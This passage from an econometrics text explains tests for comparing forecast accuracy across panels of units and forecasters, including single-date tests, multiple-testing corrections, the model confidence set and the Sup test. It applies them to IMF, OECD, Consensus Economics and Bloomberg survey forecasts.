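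Rejecting the unconditional null would support a broader claim, but a single date allows this only if common shocks cancel. Even then, the result generalises to other shocks but not necessarily to other dates. It shows that one forecaster had smaller unit-specific errors on this date, perhaps because of a team of analysts that has since left. A claim of lasting skill requires evidence of the same advantage on other dates.

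When common shocks do not cancel, changing the critical value cannot fix the single-date test of the unconditional null. A single date provides only one draw of the common shock, which is not enough to estimate how much the shock varies. Adding units only makes the estimate of that draw's effect more precise.

### Splitting the difference into bias and variance

Once the analyst has found a difference on a particular date, it helps to know where it came from. Given the shock, forecast $m$ has a bias of $b_{m,it} = \lambda_{m,i}f_t$ for unit $i$, and the unit-specific error adds a variance of $\sigma_{m,i}^2$. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the expected differential has two parts:

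$$E(\bar d_t \mid f_t,\lambda) = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(b_{1,it}^2 - b_{2,it}^2\right)}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sigma_{1,i}^2 - \sigma_{2,i}^2\right)}_{\text{unit-specific variance}} .$$

In the recession from the previous example, the squared-bias part is $25 - 16 = 9$ and the variance part is $1 - 2.44 = -1.44$. Forecaster 2 anticipated the recession better, but forecaster 1 knew more about individual units, which can't be seen from the overall differential of 7.56.

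There are three ways to estimate the split. The simplest assumes that all the units in a group, such as an industry, have the same loading. The mean error in the group then estimates the bias, and the variance of the errors around that mean estimates the unit-specific variance. This works with a single date. With $n_g$ units in the group, mean error $\bar e_{m,g}$ and variance $s_{m,g}^2$, the estimate of the squared bias is

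$$\hat b_{m,g}^2 = \bar e_{m,g}^{\,2} - \frac{s_{m,g}^2}{n_g} .$$

The correction is needed because the square of a noisy mean is, on average, larger than the square of the true mean. It matters little in a group of 100 units but can matter a lot in a group of five.

If the two forecasts have mean errors of −5 and −4 and error variances of 1 and 2.44, with 100 units in one group, the bias part is 9 (standard error 1.6) and the variance part is −1.44 (standard error 0.37). Both are significant, with opposite signs. If the loadings differ within the group, some of the bias ends up in the variance part. For example, if the loadings of forecast 1 have a standard deviation of 0.2, a shock of −5 moves 1 point of its loss from the bias part to the variance part, leaving the total differential unchanged.

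With a longer record, the analyst can estimate a separate loading for each unit. One method approximates the common shock at each date by the average error across units, since the unit-specific errors largely cancel in a big panel. The analyst then regresses each unit's errors on this average over time. The fitted value at the date of interest estimates the bias, and the residuals are used to estimate the unit-specific variance. The method fails if the loadings average close to zero, because the shock then barely affects the average error. A single average also cannot represent several common shocks.

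Principal components analysis avoids both limitations by estimating the factors and loadings together. Here the analyst applies it to the forecast errors, whereas the factor-based test of the overall null applies it to the loss differentials. The analyst combines the errors of both forecasts in one data set so that their biases are expressed in terms of the same shocks. The analyst also has to choose the number of factors, which is difficult in a small panel, and factors too weak to detect end up in the variance part.

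Both methods that use a longer record assume the loadings are stable. A forecaster who changed models just before a crisis may have a different loading during it. The group method does not have this problem, but with only one date it cannot distinguish a common shock from a habit of being too optimistic. A mean error of −5 could come from a 5-point surprise, or from a 4-point surprise and forecasts that are always 1 point too high.

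### Simulations with the same and with different shocks

Qu and colleagues included the single-date test in their simulations for the panel tests, in designs where its conditional null holds. The table gives the single-date test's false rejection rates at a nominal 5% level, each from 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Design | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Independent units, coefficient 0.5 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
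| Independent units, coefficient 0.8 | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Both forecasts face the same factors, five groups | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Both forecasts face the same factors, ten groups | 5.2% | 4.2% |

Persistence harms S3 but not the single-date test, which makes no use of the correlation between dates.

The last two designs have one factor for all units and another for each group. Forecast errors for different units are strongly correlated, but both forecasts have the same factors, so the squared factors cancel in the loss differentials. The cancellation also keeps S1, the panel test that assumes independent units, from rejecting a true null far too often. Over 1,000 dates, S1 rejected a true null 6–7% of the time when the two forecasts shared the same factors and 66–85% when each had its own, although the forecast errors were equally correlated across units in both cases.

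Two forecasts can have different factors if they rely on different inputs. For example, one forecaster may use a poor assumption about oil prices for every country, while another makes a mistake about interest rates. Qu and colleagues report that the single-date test rejects too often in designs where the factors differ, and they leave it out of their power comparison for those designs.

Suppose each forecast has its own shock, common to all units, and its error for each unit is that shock plus a unit-specific error, with all of these independent and standard normal. The two forecasts are then equally accurate unconditionally. But on a date when the shocks are 1.0 and 0.5, the expected differential is $1.0^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ for every unit. With 100 units, the standard error of the average differential is 0.3, and $Z_t$ is typically about 2.5. Over all possible shocks, a rough calculation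 gives a rejection rate of about 58% with 100 units and 82% with 1,000. For the unconditional null, false rejections therefore become more frequent as units are added. Most of these rejections are correct for the conditional null, because one forecast did have the larger common error on that date.

The two-factor design of Akgun and colleagues is similar, because the factors enter the loss differentials directly. With 100 units, the single-date test would reject on about 87% of dates, even though neither forecast is better on average. Qu and colleagues did not run the test on this design because, they explain, the conditional null does not hold there.

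Even when it is valid, the single-date test has low power. Qu and colleagues compared tests on panels of 100 independent units and 50 dates. The single-date test, which used only the last date, had the lowest power. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, the standard error of a mean from one date is about 5.5 times that of a mean from all 50. The ratio falls to about 3.3 with a coefficient of 0.8, because each further date adds less new information. The whole panel is therefore the better choice for an analyst who has a long record and wants to compare average accuracy.

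### Earnings forecasts from brokerage firms

Single-date tests suit company earnings, which Qu and colleagues study, because analysts forecast the earnings of many companies every quarter.

Some of the shocks in such data probably cancel. An unexpected recession that lowers profits everywhere, or a change in the oil price that affects all energy companies, may lead analysts at two brokerages to make equal errors. But if one brokerage's economists give all its analysts an overly optimistic outlook for the economy, the mistake affects every forecast from that brokerage but none of its rival's. The split into bias and variance can help separate this kind of mistake from a difference in knowledge of individual companies.

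A comparison of two brokerages can include only companies that both covered in that quarter, so it does not show how accurate either firm was on the other companies it covered. A brokerage that publishes later in the quarter has more information. If the researcher does not align the publication dates, a significant difference in accuracy may reflect timing rather than skill.

Testing every quarter also makes false rejections likely. Over twenty years, an analyst comparing two brokerages would run 80 tests. If the tests are independent and use the 5% level, about four would reject even if the brokerages were always equally accurate, and the chance of at least one rejection is 98%. The probability of eight or more is about 5%. Six brokerages would form 15 pairs and require 1,200 tests, of which about 60 would reject by chance. An analyst who reports the most striking quarter therefore has little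 evidence of a difference in accuracy. The 5% level is appropriate for a quarter chosen in advance.

*Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) develops tests of whether any forecaster was superior at any point in time, controlling for luck across all the comparisons. To find out whether an advantage depends on conditions such as recessions, the analyst has to relate relative accuracy to those conditions over many dates. *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan) provides a method for this, in which relative performance depends on economic variables.

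## Comparing many forecasters or many units at once

Testing every country or every forecaster separately produces false findings, just as testing every quarter does. If two forecasts are equally accurate for each of 100 countries, about five of the 100 tests at the 5% level will still reject equal accuracy.

### Why counting significant units is not a test

Comparing the number of rejections with the five expected by chance is unreliable when common shocks make the tests dependent. If the tests are independent, ten or more false rejections occur in only 2.8% of samples, so a count of ten would be strong evidence against equal accuracy. The table assumes that the 100 test statistics are standard normal and that every pair has the same correlation.

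| Correlation between test statistics | Average number of false rejections | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 22% | 15% |

When countries are dependent, the average number of false rejections is still five, but they tend to occur in the same samples. With a correlation of 0.5, the test rejects for about 20 or more countries in the worst 5% of samples, and nearly all of these rejections favour the same forecast.

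The count of significant results can also miss a real difference. If forecast 2 is slightly better in all 100 countries, so that each country's test statistic averages 0.5, the test will be significant in only about eight of them. If the countries are independent, the pooled test statistic will be around 5, which is very strong evidence of a difference. Tests on individual units are useful for finding a few large differences, and pooled tests are useful for finding a small difference that most units share.

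### Corrections for many tests

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when there are no rejections. In a hypothetical example, an analyst tests ten countries and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.0055, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.03, with the other five above 0.2.

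| Method | Rule at the 5% level | Rejections | Error rate it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Compare each p-value with 0.05 | 5 | That of each single test |
| Bonferroni | Compare each p-value with 0.05/10 | 1 | Familywise |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 | Familywise |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/10$, and reject the $k$ smallest | 4 | False discovery |

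Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except simplicity. Both work under any dependence between the tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is guaranteed to work when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits an analyst who wants a list of countries to investigate and can tolerate some mistakes. However, the 5% is an average over possible samples, so if a common shock affects most countries, many samples will contain no false findings and a few will contain a long list of them. An analyst who wants to pick one forecaster and rely on it needs the stricter familywise control.

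The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence between the test statistics, but its threshold is higher than necessary when they are positively correlated. With 100 units, it requires a test statistic above 3.48 in absolute value. If every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, a threshold of 3.30 is enough to keep the familywise error rate at 5%, and if the correlation is 0.9, 2.67 is enough. A bootstrap, which simulates new samples from the observed data, can estimate the right threshold without a model of the dependence.

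### Resampling whole dates

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed such a bootstrap for comparing many forecasts with one benchmark. He illustrates the problem with a newsletter scam, in which a swindler tells half the recipients that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week, the swindler repeats this with only those who received the correct prediction. If he starts with 1,024 people, one of them will have received ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks.

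Let the benchmark be forecast 1 and competitor $m$ be forecast 2, with loss differential $d_{mt}$ at date $t$. The null hypothesis is that no competitor is better than the benchmark:

$$\max_m E(d_{mt}) \le 0 .$$

The test statistic is the largest scaled average, $V=\max_m\sqrt T\,\bar d_m$. To find out how large $V$ could be by luck, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw a new record of $T$ dates from the old one, with replacement and in blocks of consecutive dates. Keep all the loss differentials from each date together.
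2. For each competitor, subtract its actual mean from its mean in the new record and multiply by $\sqrt T$. Note the largest result.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as large as $V$.

Drawing whole dates preserves the dependence between series. In the small panel of four countries and eight years, all four countries had negative differentials in year 4. Whenever the bootstrap draws year 4, it includes all four negative values, so the simulated samples contain the same common shocks as the real one. If the analyst drew years separately for each country, the shocks would average out and the threshold would be wrong. Drawing blocks of consecutive dates also preserves dependence over time. But the bootstrap cannot create shocks missing from the record, so a short panel without a crisis remains misleading.

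The same resampling can test the joint null of equal accuracy for every unit. The analyst replaces the competitors with the units and uses the largest absolute t-statistic as the test statistic.

White's original test loses power when poor and irrelevant competitors are added, as Hansen (2003) points out in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*. In an invented example, competitor A has a scaled average of 2.5 with a standard error of 1, so on its own it passes the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64. A second, independent competitor, B, is much worse than the benchmark and has a standard error of 5. When B is included, Step 2 treats it as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so its noise raises the threshold to 8.2 and A is no longer significant.

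Dividing each average by its standard error lowers the threshold to 1.96, and A is significant again. Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability does this and also stops treating clearly inferior competitors as equal to the benchmark. With 200 dates, competitors with a t-statistic below about −1.8 have almost no influence on the threshold.

### The model confidence set

Often there is no natural benchmark, and the analyst wants to know which forecaster is best. The data may not be enough to identify one, so Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, construct a set that contains the best forecaster, or all the best ones if several tie, with a chosen probability such as 95%.

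For forecasters $i$ and $j$, let $t_{ij}$ be the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the loss of $i$ minus the loss of $j$. The algorithm starts with all the forecasters:

1. Test whether all the remaining forecasters are equally accurate, using the largest $|t_{ij}|$ over all pairs and a bootstrap threshold.
2. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining forecasters form the confidence set.
3. If it rejects, remove the forecaster $i$ with the largest $t_{ij}$ against any other, and return to step 1.

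In an invented example with five forecasters, the successive tests have these p-values:

| Next to be removed | p-value of the test | Confidence-set p-value |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A | – | 1.00 |

At the 5% level, the algorithm removes E and stops, so the 95% set is A, B, C and D. The test that would have removed C has a p-value of 0.03, but the algorithm never reaches it. The last column therefore gives the highest p-value up to that step, and a forecaster is in the 95% set if this number is at least 0.05. The 90% set contains only A and B.

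With a long record, errors do not accumulate over the many tests. The tests remove every inferior forecaster first, so a best one can be removed only when all the remaining forecasters are equally good. At that point a 5% test wrongly rejects 5% of the time, and if it does not reject, the algorithm stops.

The test and the removal rule have to match. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), in *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"*, report that a programming error had paired one of their removal rules with the wrong statistic, which affected some of the original simulations and the inflation application. They recommend the version above, which has more power than their alternative based on each forecaster's distance from the average.

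For a panel, the analyst can average each forecaster's losses over the units at each date and apply the algorithm to these averages. This approach allows any dependence between units. A large set means the data contain little information, and it may include poor forecasters. Qu and colleagues add that even a small set may contain only the least bad forecasters, because the method compares forecasters only with each other.

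### The Sup test

Surveys of economists add a further dimension, because many forecasters each predict many variables. For these data, Qu and colleagues developed the Sup test, named after the supremum, or largest value. Let $\mu_{im}$ be the expected loss differential for variable $i$ between a benchmark and forecaster $m$, with positive values favouring the forecaster. The test covers several null hypotheses:

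| Question | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does anyone beat the benchmark for variable $i$? | $\max_m \mu_{im}\le 0$ |
| Is anyone a skilled generalist? | $\max_m \frac1n\sum_i\mu_{im}\le 0$ |
| Is anyone a specialist in group $g$? | $\max_m \frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mu_{im}\le 0$ |
| Does forecaster $m$ beat the benchmark for any variable? | $\max_i \mu_{im}\le 0$ |
| Does anyone beat it for any variable? | $\max_i\max_m \mu_{im}\le 0$ |

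For the last and broadest null, the statistic is

$$R=\max_{i,m}\frac{1}{\hat a_{im}\sqrt T}\sum_{t} d_{im,t},$$

where $\hat a_{im}$ is the standard deviation of the loss differentials. Qu and colleagues prefer this to a long-run standard deviation, which is too noisy when there are few blocks of dates.

Instead of drawing dates, the bootstrap divides the record into $K$ blocks $H_1,\dots,H_K$ and multiplies each block by a random number $\xi_j$ from the standard normal distribution:

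$$R^*=\max_{i,m}\frac{1}{\hat a_{im}\sqrt T}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\xi_j\sum_{t\in H_j}\tilde d_{im,t}.$$

Here $\tilde d_{im,t}$ is the differential minus its mean. The paper's main text omits this subtraction, but the proofs include it. Without it, a real advantage would raise the threshold. All forecasters and variables share the same $\xi_j$ in a given block, so series that moved together in the data also move together in the simulation. Repeating the simulation many times gives the threshold for $R$. Every forecaster-variable pair whose statistic exceeds the threshold counts as a finding, and the familywise error rate stays at or below the chosen level in large samples.

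The number of comparisons can be much larger than the number of dates, because the threshold grows slowly. For independent comparisons, the one-sided 5% threshold rises only from 3.28 with 100 comparisons to 3.88 with 1,000. In some simulation designs, dividing by $\hat a_{im}$ increased power from 10–20% to 70–80%. The test rejected too often with 25 dates and too rarely in large panels with longer records, so Qu and colleagues used a nominal level of 10% for their data.

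### Do any economists beat the average?

The data come from Bloomberg's survey of economists and cover 14 US variables, such as inflation, unemployment and housing starts, with 111 to 254 dates each. All forecasts date from seven to ten days before the official release. For each variable, between 38 and 153 firms made at least five forecasts, giving 1,273 firm-variable pairs.

Qu and colleagues compared each firm with an AR(1) model and with the average forecast of all survey participants. The second benchmark is much harder to beat. If $M$ forecasters have errors $e_m$ with mean $\bar e$ at some date, then

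$$\frac1M\sum_m e_m^2=\bar e^{\,2}+\frac1M\sum_m(e_m-\bar e)^2 .$$

The left side is the forecasters' average squared error, and $\bar e^{\,2}$ is the squared error of the average forecast. Any disagreement between forecasters therefore makes the average forecast more accurate than a typical individual one. For most of the variables, the difference was 10–30%.

The next table totals the findings across the 14 variables. The separate tests are one-sided at the 5% level, and the Sup test corrects for the number of firms within each variable.

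| Firms are significantly | Separate Diebold-Mariano tests | Sup test for each variable |
|---|---|---|
| Better than AR(1) | 696 | 205 |
| Worse than AR(1) | 15 | 0 |
| Better than the average forecast | 28 | 2 |
| Worse than the average forecast | 410 | 47 |

The 28 apparent successes against the average forecast are weak evidence of skill. If every firm were exactly as accurate as the average forecast, about 64 of the 1,273 tests would reject in the firms' favour by chance. The two that survive the Sup test are also weak evidence, because 14 separate tests at the 10% level could produce one or two false rejections.

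In the broadest test, which covers all firms and the 11 monthly variables together, one firm beats the average forecast, for the monthly change in US employment, but that firm took part only during 2005. When Qu and colleagues required at least 25 forecasts, no firm beat the average forecast for any variable, and 11 firms were significantly worse. They also found no generalists, and no specialists in inflation, housing, growth, the labour market or interest rates.

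In tests for single years, which use the variation across variables as in the previous section, Commerzbank beat the average forecast in 2018 and JP Morgan beat it in 2019. This is weak evidence, because the method relies on a large number of variables and there were at most 14.

These results concern forecasts made days before a release, when everyone has similar information. Most firms beat the AR(1) model for most variables, so the results don't show that economists lack skill. But the average forecast is a safer choice than the forecast of the firm with the best record.

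### Are the forecasters equally good?

A forecaster can be better than most others without beating their average forecast. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010; journal version 2012), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, therefore tested whether all forecasters have equal ability. They used predictions of US output and inflation from 309 participants in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009.

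They divided each squared error by the average squared error of all participants in that quarter, so that forecasters weren't penalized for taking part in turbulent quarters. Each forecaster's score was the average of these ratios, and lower was better. They then randomly reassigned the errors among the participants within each quarter and recalculated all the scores, repeating this 1,000 times. Each simulated forecaster took part in the same quarters as the real one, and any shock common to all forecasters stayed in its original quarter.

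Among forecasters with at least ten forecasts, the worst did much worse than luck would explain. For current-quarter output, the worst score was 6.7, while the worst in the simulations was usually between 2.0 and 3.4. After removing the 20% of forecasters with the worst scores, D'Agostino and colleagues found little evidence of differences among the rest. The table shows their results for this smaller group, with the range that contained 90% of the simulations.

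| Forecast | Best score | Range under equal ability | Score at the 25th percentile | Range under equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, current quarter | 0.41 | 0.32–0.56 | 0.73 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.34 | 0.30–0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Output, one year ahead | 0.44 | 0.42–0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 0.44 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.81 | 0.82–0.88 |

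The best forecasters were no better than the luckiest ones in the simulations. But the score at the 25th percentile was better than the simulated range in all four cases, so the remaining forecasters do not look entirely equal. Some of this difference may reflect persistence rather than ability, because one correct judgement about a recession can improve a forecaster's results for several quarters, while the reshuffling treats each quarter as a separate draw.

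The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All?* (2007), an earlier study of year-ahead forecasts since 1983, also found that forecasters who did better than average in one year did so again no more often than expected by chance. Overall, the evidence for unusually bad forecasters is much stronger than for unusually good ones.

### Rank tests in forecasting competitions

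Forecasting competitions compare several methods on hundreds or thousands of series, and often use ranks because the series have different scales. The Friedman test ranks the $K$ methods from 1 to $K$ on each of $n$ series. If the methods are equally good, each has an expected average rank of $(K+1)/2$. With $\bar R_k$ as the average rank of method $k$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12n}{K(K+1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar R_k-\frac{K+1}{2}\right)^2 ,$$

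which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

If the test rejects, the Nemenyi test shows which methods differ. Two methods are significantly different if their average ranks are further apart than

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6n}} ,$$

where $q$ corrects for the number of pairs and is 2.73 for five methods at the 5% level. With 1,000 series, the critical distance is 0.19. Multiple comparisons with the best, as competitions commonly apply it, uses the same distance but compares each method only with the one that has the lowest average rank.

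All three procedures assume that the series are independent. If one shock favours the same method on many series, the ranks are correlated and the variance of each average rank is multiplied by $1+(n-1)r$, where $n$ is the number of series and $r$ is the correlation between the ranks on any two of them. With five methods, 1,000 series and $r = 0.01$, this factor is 11. The Friedman test then rejects a true null about 93% of the time, and the critical distance should be 0.64 instead of 0.19.

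Economists have also used the Friedman statistic with dates in place of series. As D'Agostino and colleagues recount, Stekler ranked 24 organisations in each period between 1977 and 1982 and added up each one's ranks. After correcting an error in Stekler's formula, Batchelor could not reject equal ability. Ranking within each period removes shocks that affect all forecasters equally, but the test still requires the ranks to be independent across periods and every forecaster to take part in every period.

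If a competition covers many dates, the analyst can average each method's ranks over the series at each date and then resample whole dates, as in the reality check. Resampling dates is impossible if all the forecasts are for the same date.

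## What the tests found about IMF, OECD and private forecasts

Economists have mainly applied these tests to forecasts of countries' growth and inflation. Qu and colleagues compared IMF forecasts with those from Consensus Economics and a simple statistical model. Akgun and colleagues compared IMF forecasts with those from the OECD and a random walk. Most of the differences in accuracy they found are small, and several depend on the choice of test, country groups or loss function.

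### Growth forecasts from the IMF and Consensus Economics

The IMF publishes its World Economic Outlook every April and October, with forecasts for the current year and the next. Each outcome therefore has four forecasts, the first from April of the previous year and the last from October of the year itself. Consensus Economics, a London firm, surveys private forecasters every month, and Qu and colleagues used its April and October surveys. The two sources overlap on growth for 85 countries and on inflation for 86. The longest records run from 1990 to 2019, but many countries' records start later.

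The statistical model is a first-order autoregression for each country. Qu and colleagues re-estimated it every year on data going back to 1985 and compared its forecasts from 1995 onwards with the IMF's next-year forecasts. The loss is squared error throughout.

The table gives p-values for growth, with the April forecast first and the October forecast second in each cell. The Sup test is one-sided, and its null hypothesis is that the IMF is no better than its rival for any country.

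| Test | Consensus, next year | Consensus, current year | Autoregression, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel Diebold-Mariano | 0.33, 0.62 | 0.35, 1.00 | 0.15, 0.01 |
| t-test on yearly averages | 0.49, 0.62 | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.05 |
| t-test on regional averages | 0.32, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.81 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Regional t-test, decorrelated | 0.84, 0.54 | 0.48, 0.88 | 0.16, 0.04 |
| Sup test | 0.40, 0.26 | 0.10, 0.01 | <0.005, <0.005 |

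Tests of average accuracy find no significant difference between the IMF and Consensus forecasts. For the October current-year forecasts, the pooled test statistic is 0.00, but the Sup test has a p-value of 0.01. The results can differ because the pooled test averages over all countries, while the Sup test uses the country where the IMF did best relative to Consensus. The evidence that the IMF was more accurate for at least one country is only moderate, since Qu and colleagues ran eight Sup tests on this pair of sources (four horizons in two directions).

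The IMF's October forecasts for the next year beat the autoregression in every test, with a pooled statistic of 2.45. The results for the April forecasts are less clear. They were more accurate than the autoregression in all seven regions, and the regional t-test, which treats the regions as independent, gives a p-value of 0.06. But the regions share shocks, and after decorrelation the p-value rises to 0.16, close to the pooled test's 0.15.

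Qu and colleagues also split the years into three blocks, before, during and after the global financial crisis (1995–2006, 2007–2009 and 2010–2019). The randomization test on these blocks gave a p-value of zero for both comparisons with the autoregression. They call this very strong evidence and suggest that grouping years by economic conditions adds power. However, the result shows only that the IMF was more accurate on average in each period. With three blocks, the p-value is zero whenever all three average differences in accuracy have the same sign, which happens 25% of the time when the forecasts are equally accurate.

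According to the paper's introduction, the IMF's growth forecasts were relatively more accurate than Consensus's in 2008, an exception to the overall finding of no difference between the two. But the results section reports single-year tests only for inflation, and the three-block test finds no difference in growth forecasts at any horizon.

### Inflation forecasts and the regional pattern

For inflation, the tests disagree much more. The next table has the same layout as the one for growth.

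| Test | Consensus, next year | Consensus, current year | Autoregression, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel Diebold-Mariano | 0.04, 0.07 | <0.005, 0.01 | <0.005, <0.005 |
| t-test on yearly averages | 0.04, 0.08 | <0.005, <0.005 | <0.005, <0.005 |
| t-test on regional averages | 0.35, 0.42 | 0.08, 0.23 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Regional t-test, decorrelated | 0.70, 0.66 | 0.32, 0.18 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Sup test | 0.32, 0.52 | 0.09, <0.005 | <0.005, <0.005 |

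The pooled and yearly tests strongly favour the IMF's current-year forecasts over those of Consensus, but most of the regional tests do not. The panel Diebold-Mariano statistics for each region, where positive values favour the IMF, show why.

| Region | Next year, April | Next year, October | Current year, April | Current year, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 0.06 | −0.48 | −0.10 | −1.13 |
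| Emerging Europe | 0.45 | 1.94 | −0.51 | −1.38 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | −2.21 | −1.47 | 1.70 | 3.26 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 2.00 | 2.26 | 3.50 | 2.86 |
| Developing Asia, Middle East and Africa | 0.62 | 0.22 | 2.56 | 2.63 |

The IMF's current-year advantage comes from three of the five regions, and not from advanced economies. After Holm's correction for five tests, the advantage remains significant at the 5% level in all three regions in October, and in all but Latin America in April. Qu and colleagues see this as a sign that the IMF has special expertise in less developed economies. The regional t-test does not detect the pattern because it averages over the five regions and treats the differences between them as noise.

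The IMF and Consensus were closer in accuracy on next-year forecasts. The IMF was slightly more accurate in the pooled test, but Consensus was more accurate for Latin America in April, and no region's result remains significant after Holm's correction.

The comparison with the autoregression shows the same problem in a more extreme form. In April, the IMF was ahead in all six regions that Qu and colleagues used here, with statistics between 3.50 and 6.49, but the regional t-statistic is only 1.98. With six regions, this means that the standard deviation of the regional averages is about 1.2 times their mean. The p-value is 0.10 because the size of the IMF's lead varied so much between regions, even though it was clearly ahead in each.

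The regional randomization test comparing the IMF's April current-year forecasts with Consensus gives a p-value of zero. With five regions, this requires the IMF to be more accurate in all of them, but the regional table shows it slightly less accurate in two. The two calculations may weight the countries' incomplete records differently. Whatever the reason, this p-value is weak evidence.

Tests on single years agree with the pooled test. The IMF's current-year forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of Consensus in five or six years, depending on the horizon, and its next-year forecasts were in two. Consensus was never significantly more accurate. If the two sources were equally accurate, about 30 independent tests would produce less than one significant result in the IMF's favour on average. Two such results could easily be luck, but five would be very unlikely. Single-year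 tests reject equal accuracy too often if common shocks affect the two sources differently, so these counts probably overstate the evidence.

### How accuracy improves as the date approaches

Qu and colleagues used the same tests to compare the IMF with itself, taking an earlier forecast as forecast 1 and a later forecast of the same outcome as forecast 2. These are the pooled test statistics:

| Interval between the forecasts | Growth | Inflation |
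|---|---|---|
| April to October of the previous year | 0.56 | 2.92 |
| October to April of the target year | 1.88 | 5.41 |
| April to October of the target year | 2.17 | 6.41 |
| All 18 months | 5.92 | 6.64 |

The inflation forecasts improved at every step. The growth forecasts improved only slightly until 15 months before the target date, so Qu and colleagues conclude that useful information about growth arrives late.

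The regional results do not fully support this conclusion. Between April and October of the previous year, the growth forecasts improved significantly in emerging Europe (2.30), developing Asia (2.39) and Latin America (4.08), and the statistic for advanced economies was 1.86. Forecasts got worse only in the Commonwealth of Independent States (−0.90). The t-statistic on the regional averages is −0.03, so they sum to almost zero. After the test's scaling for region size, this one region's loss must therefore have been about as large as the gains of the other six combined, but it was too noisy to be significant. The pooled test found no improvement largely because a few volatile economies dominate squared losses.

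A later forecast can also be less accurate than an earlier one. In the single-year tests, the October 2008 forecasts of 2009 inflation were significantly less accurate than the April 2008 forecasts. Qu and colleagues explain that a sharp shock can reverse the trends that the later forecast relies on.

### The OECD against the IMF

Akgun and colleagues compared IMF and OECD forecasts of next-year growth for 29 OECD countries from 1998 to 2016. The OECD's mean squared error was only 0.009 higher than the IMF's. The panel Diebold-Mariano statistic was 0.04, with a p-value of 0.97.

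This failure to reject is more informative than many, because the average is fairly precise. The two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.2, so differences of more than about 0.4 in either direction are unlikely. If the IMF's root mean squared error were 2.0 percentage points, for example, the OECD's would probably lie between 1.9 and 2.1.

The sign of the average, however, means little. Greece had a mean differential of −2.11 and Luxembourg one of 1.95. Without Greece the overall mean would be 0.08, and without Luxembourg it would be −0.06. The sign also depends on which figures count as the outcome. In the February 2022 version of the paper, Akgun and colleagues measured each organisation's errors against its own published growth figures, and the mean was −0.049. The later version uses the IMF's figures for both organisations. The two sets of figures have a correlation of 0.995, but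 the difference between the forecasters is so small that even tiny revisions can change its sign.

Separate tests for each of the 29 countries found four differences in accuracy at the 10% level and none at the 5% level. The IMF was more accurate for Belgium, Hungary and Luxembourg, and the OECD was more accurate for Spain. About three of the 29 tests would show a difference at the 10% level by chance even if the two forecasters were equally accurate.

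Akgun and colleagues also tested the G7 and the other 22 countries as two groups, because earlier research had found that the IMF's forecasts were less biased for larger economies. On average, the IMF was ahead in the G7 (0.079) and the OECD was ahead in the other countries (−0.014). C3, the Wald test that keeps every covariance, gave a p-value of 0.81. Like the overall mean, the G7 average depends heavily on one country, and would fall to 0.01 without Italy.

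The 2022 version also used a second grouping, formed by applying K-means to the loss differentials. Every test with these groups rejected equal accuracy. Akgün and colleagues later showed that such rejections should be expected when groups are tested on the same data used to form them, even if the forecasts are equally accurate. The published comparison omits these tests.

The first of the six estimated common factors seems to track mostly one volatile economy, Türkiye, rather than shocks shared across countries. Türkiye's loading is −10.3 and accounts for about 84% of the sum of squared loadings, while no other country's loading exceeds 2.6 in absolute value. Shared shocks still matter somewhat. The test that assumes independent countries gives a statistic of 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the test that allows for dependence. This implies that the 29 countries provide as much information as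 between 8 and 20 independent ones, with the range due to rounding in the statistics.

Akgun and colleagues conclude from this factor that the OECD was more accurate in 2009 for the 20 countries with negative loadings. The signs appear to imply the opposite, because a negative loading multiplied by a negative factor value raises the loss differential, and a higher differential means the IMF was more accurate.

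### The IMF against a random walk

In their second application, Akgun and colleagues test forecasts of next year's inflation for 127 countries from 1991 to 2019, after dropping five countries with hyperinflation. The table shows the mean difference in absolute error, in percentage points, followed by p-values from the tests that allow for any dependence between countries. The difference is the error of the IMF (forecast 1) minus that of the random walk (forecast 2), so a positive value means the random walk was more accurate.

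| | 1991–2019 | 1991–2006 | 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Other OECD countries | −0.33 | −0.63 | 0.02 |
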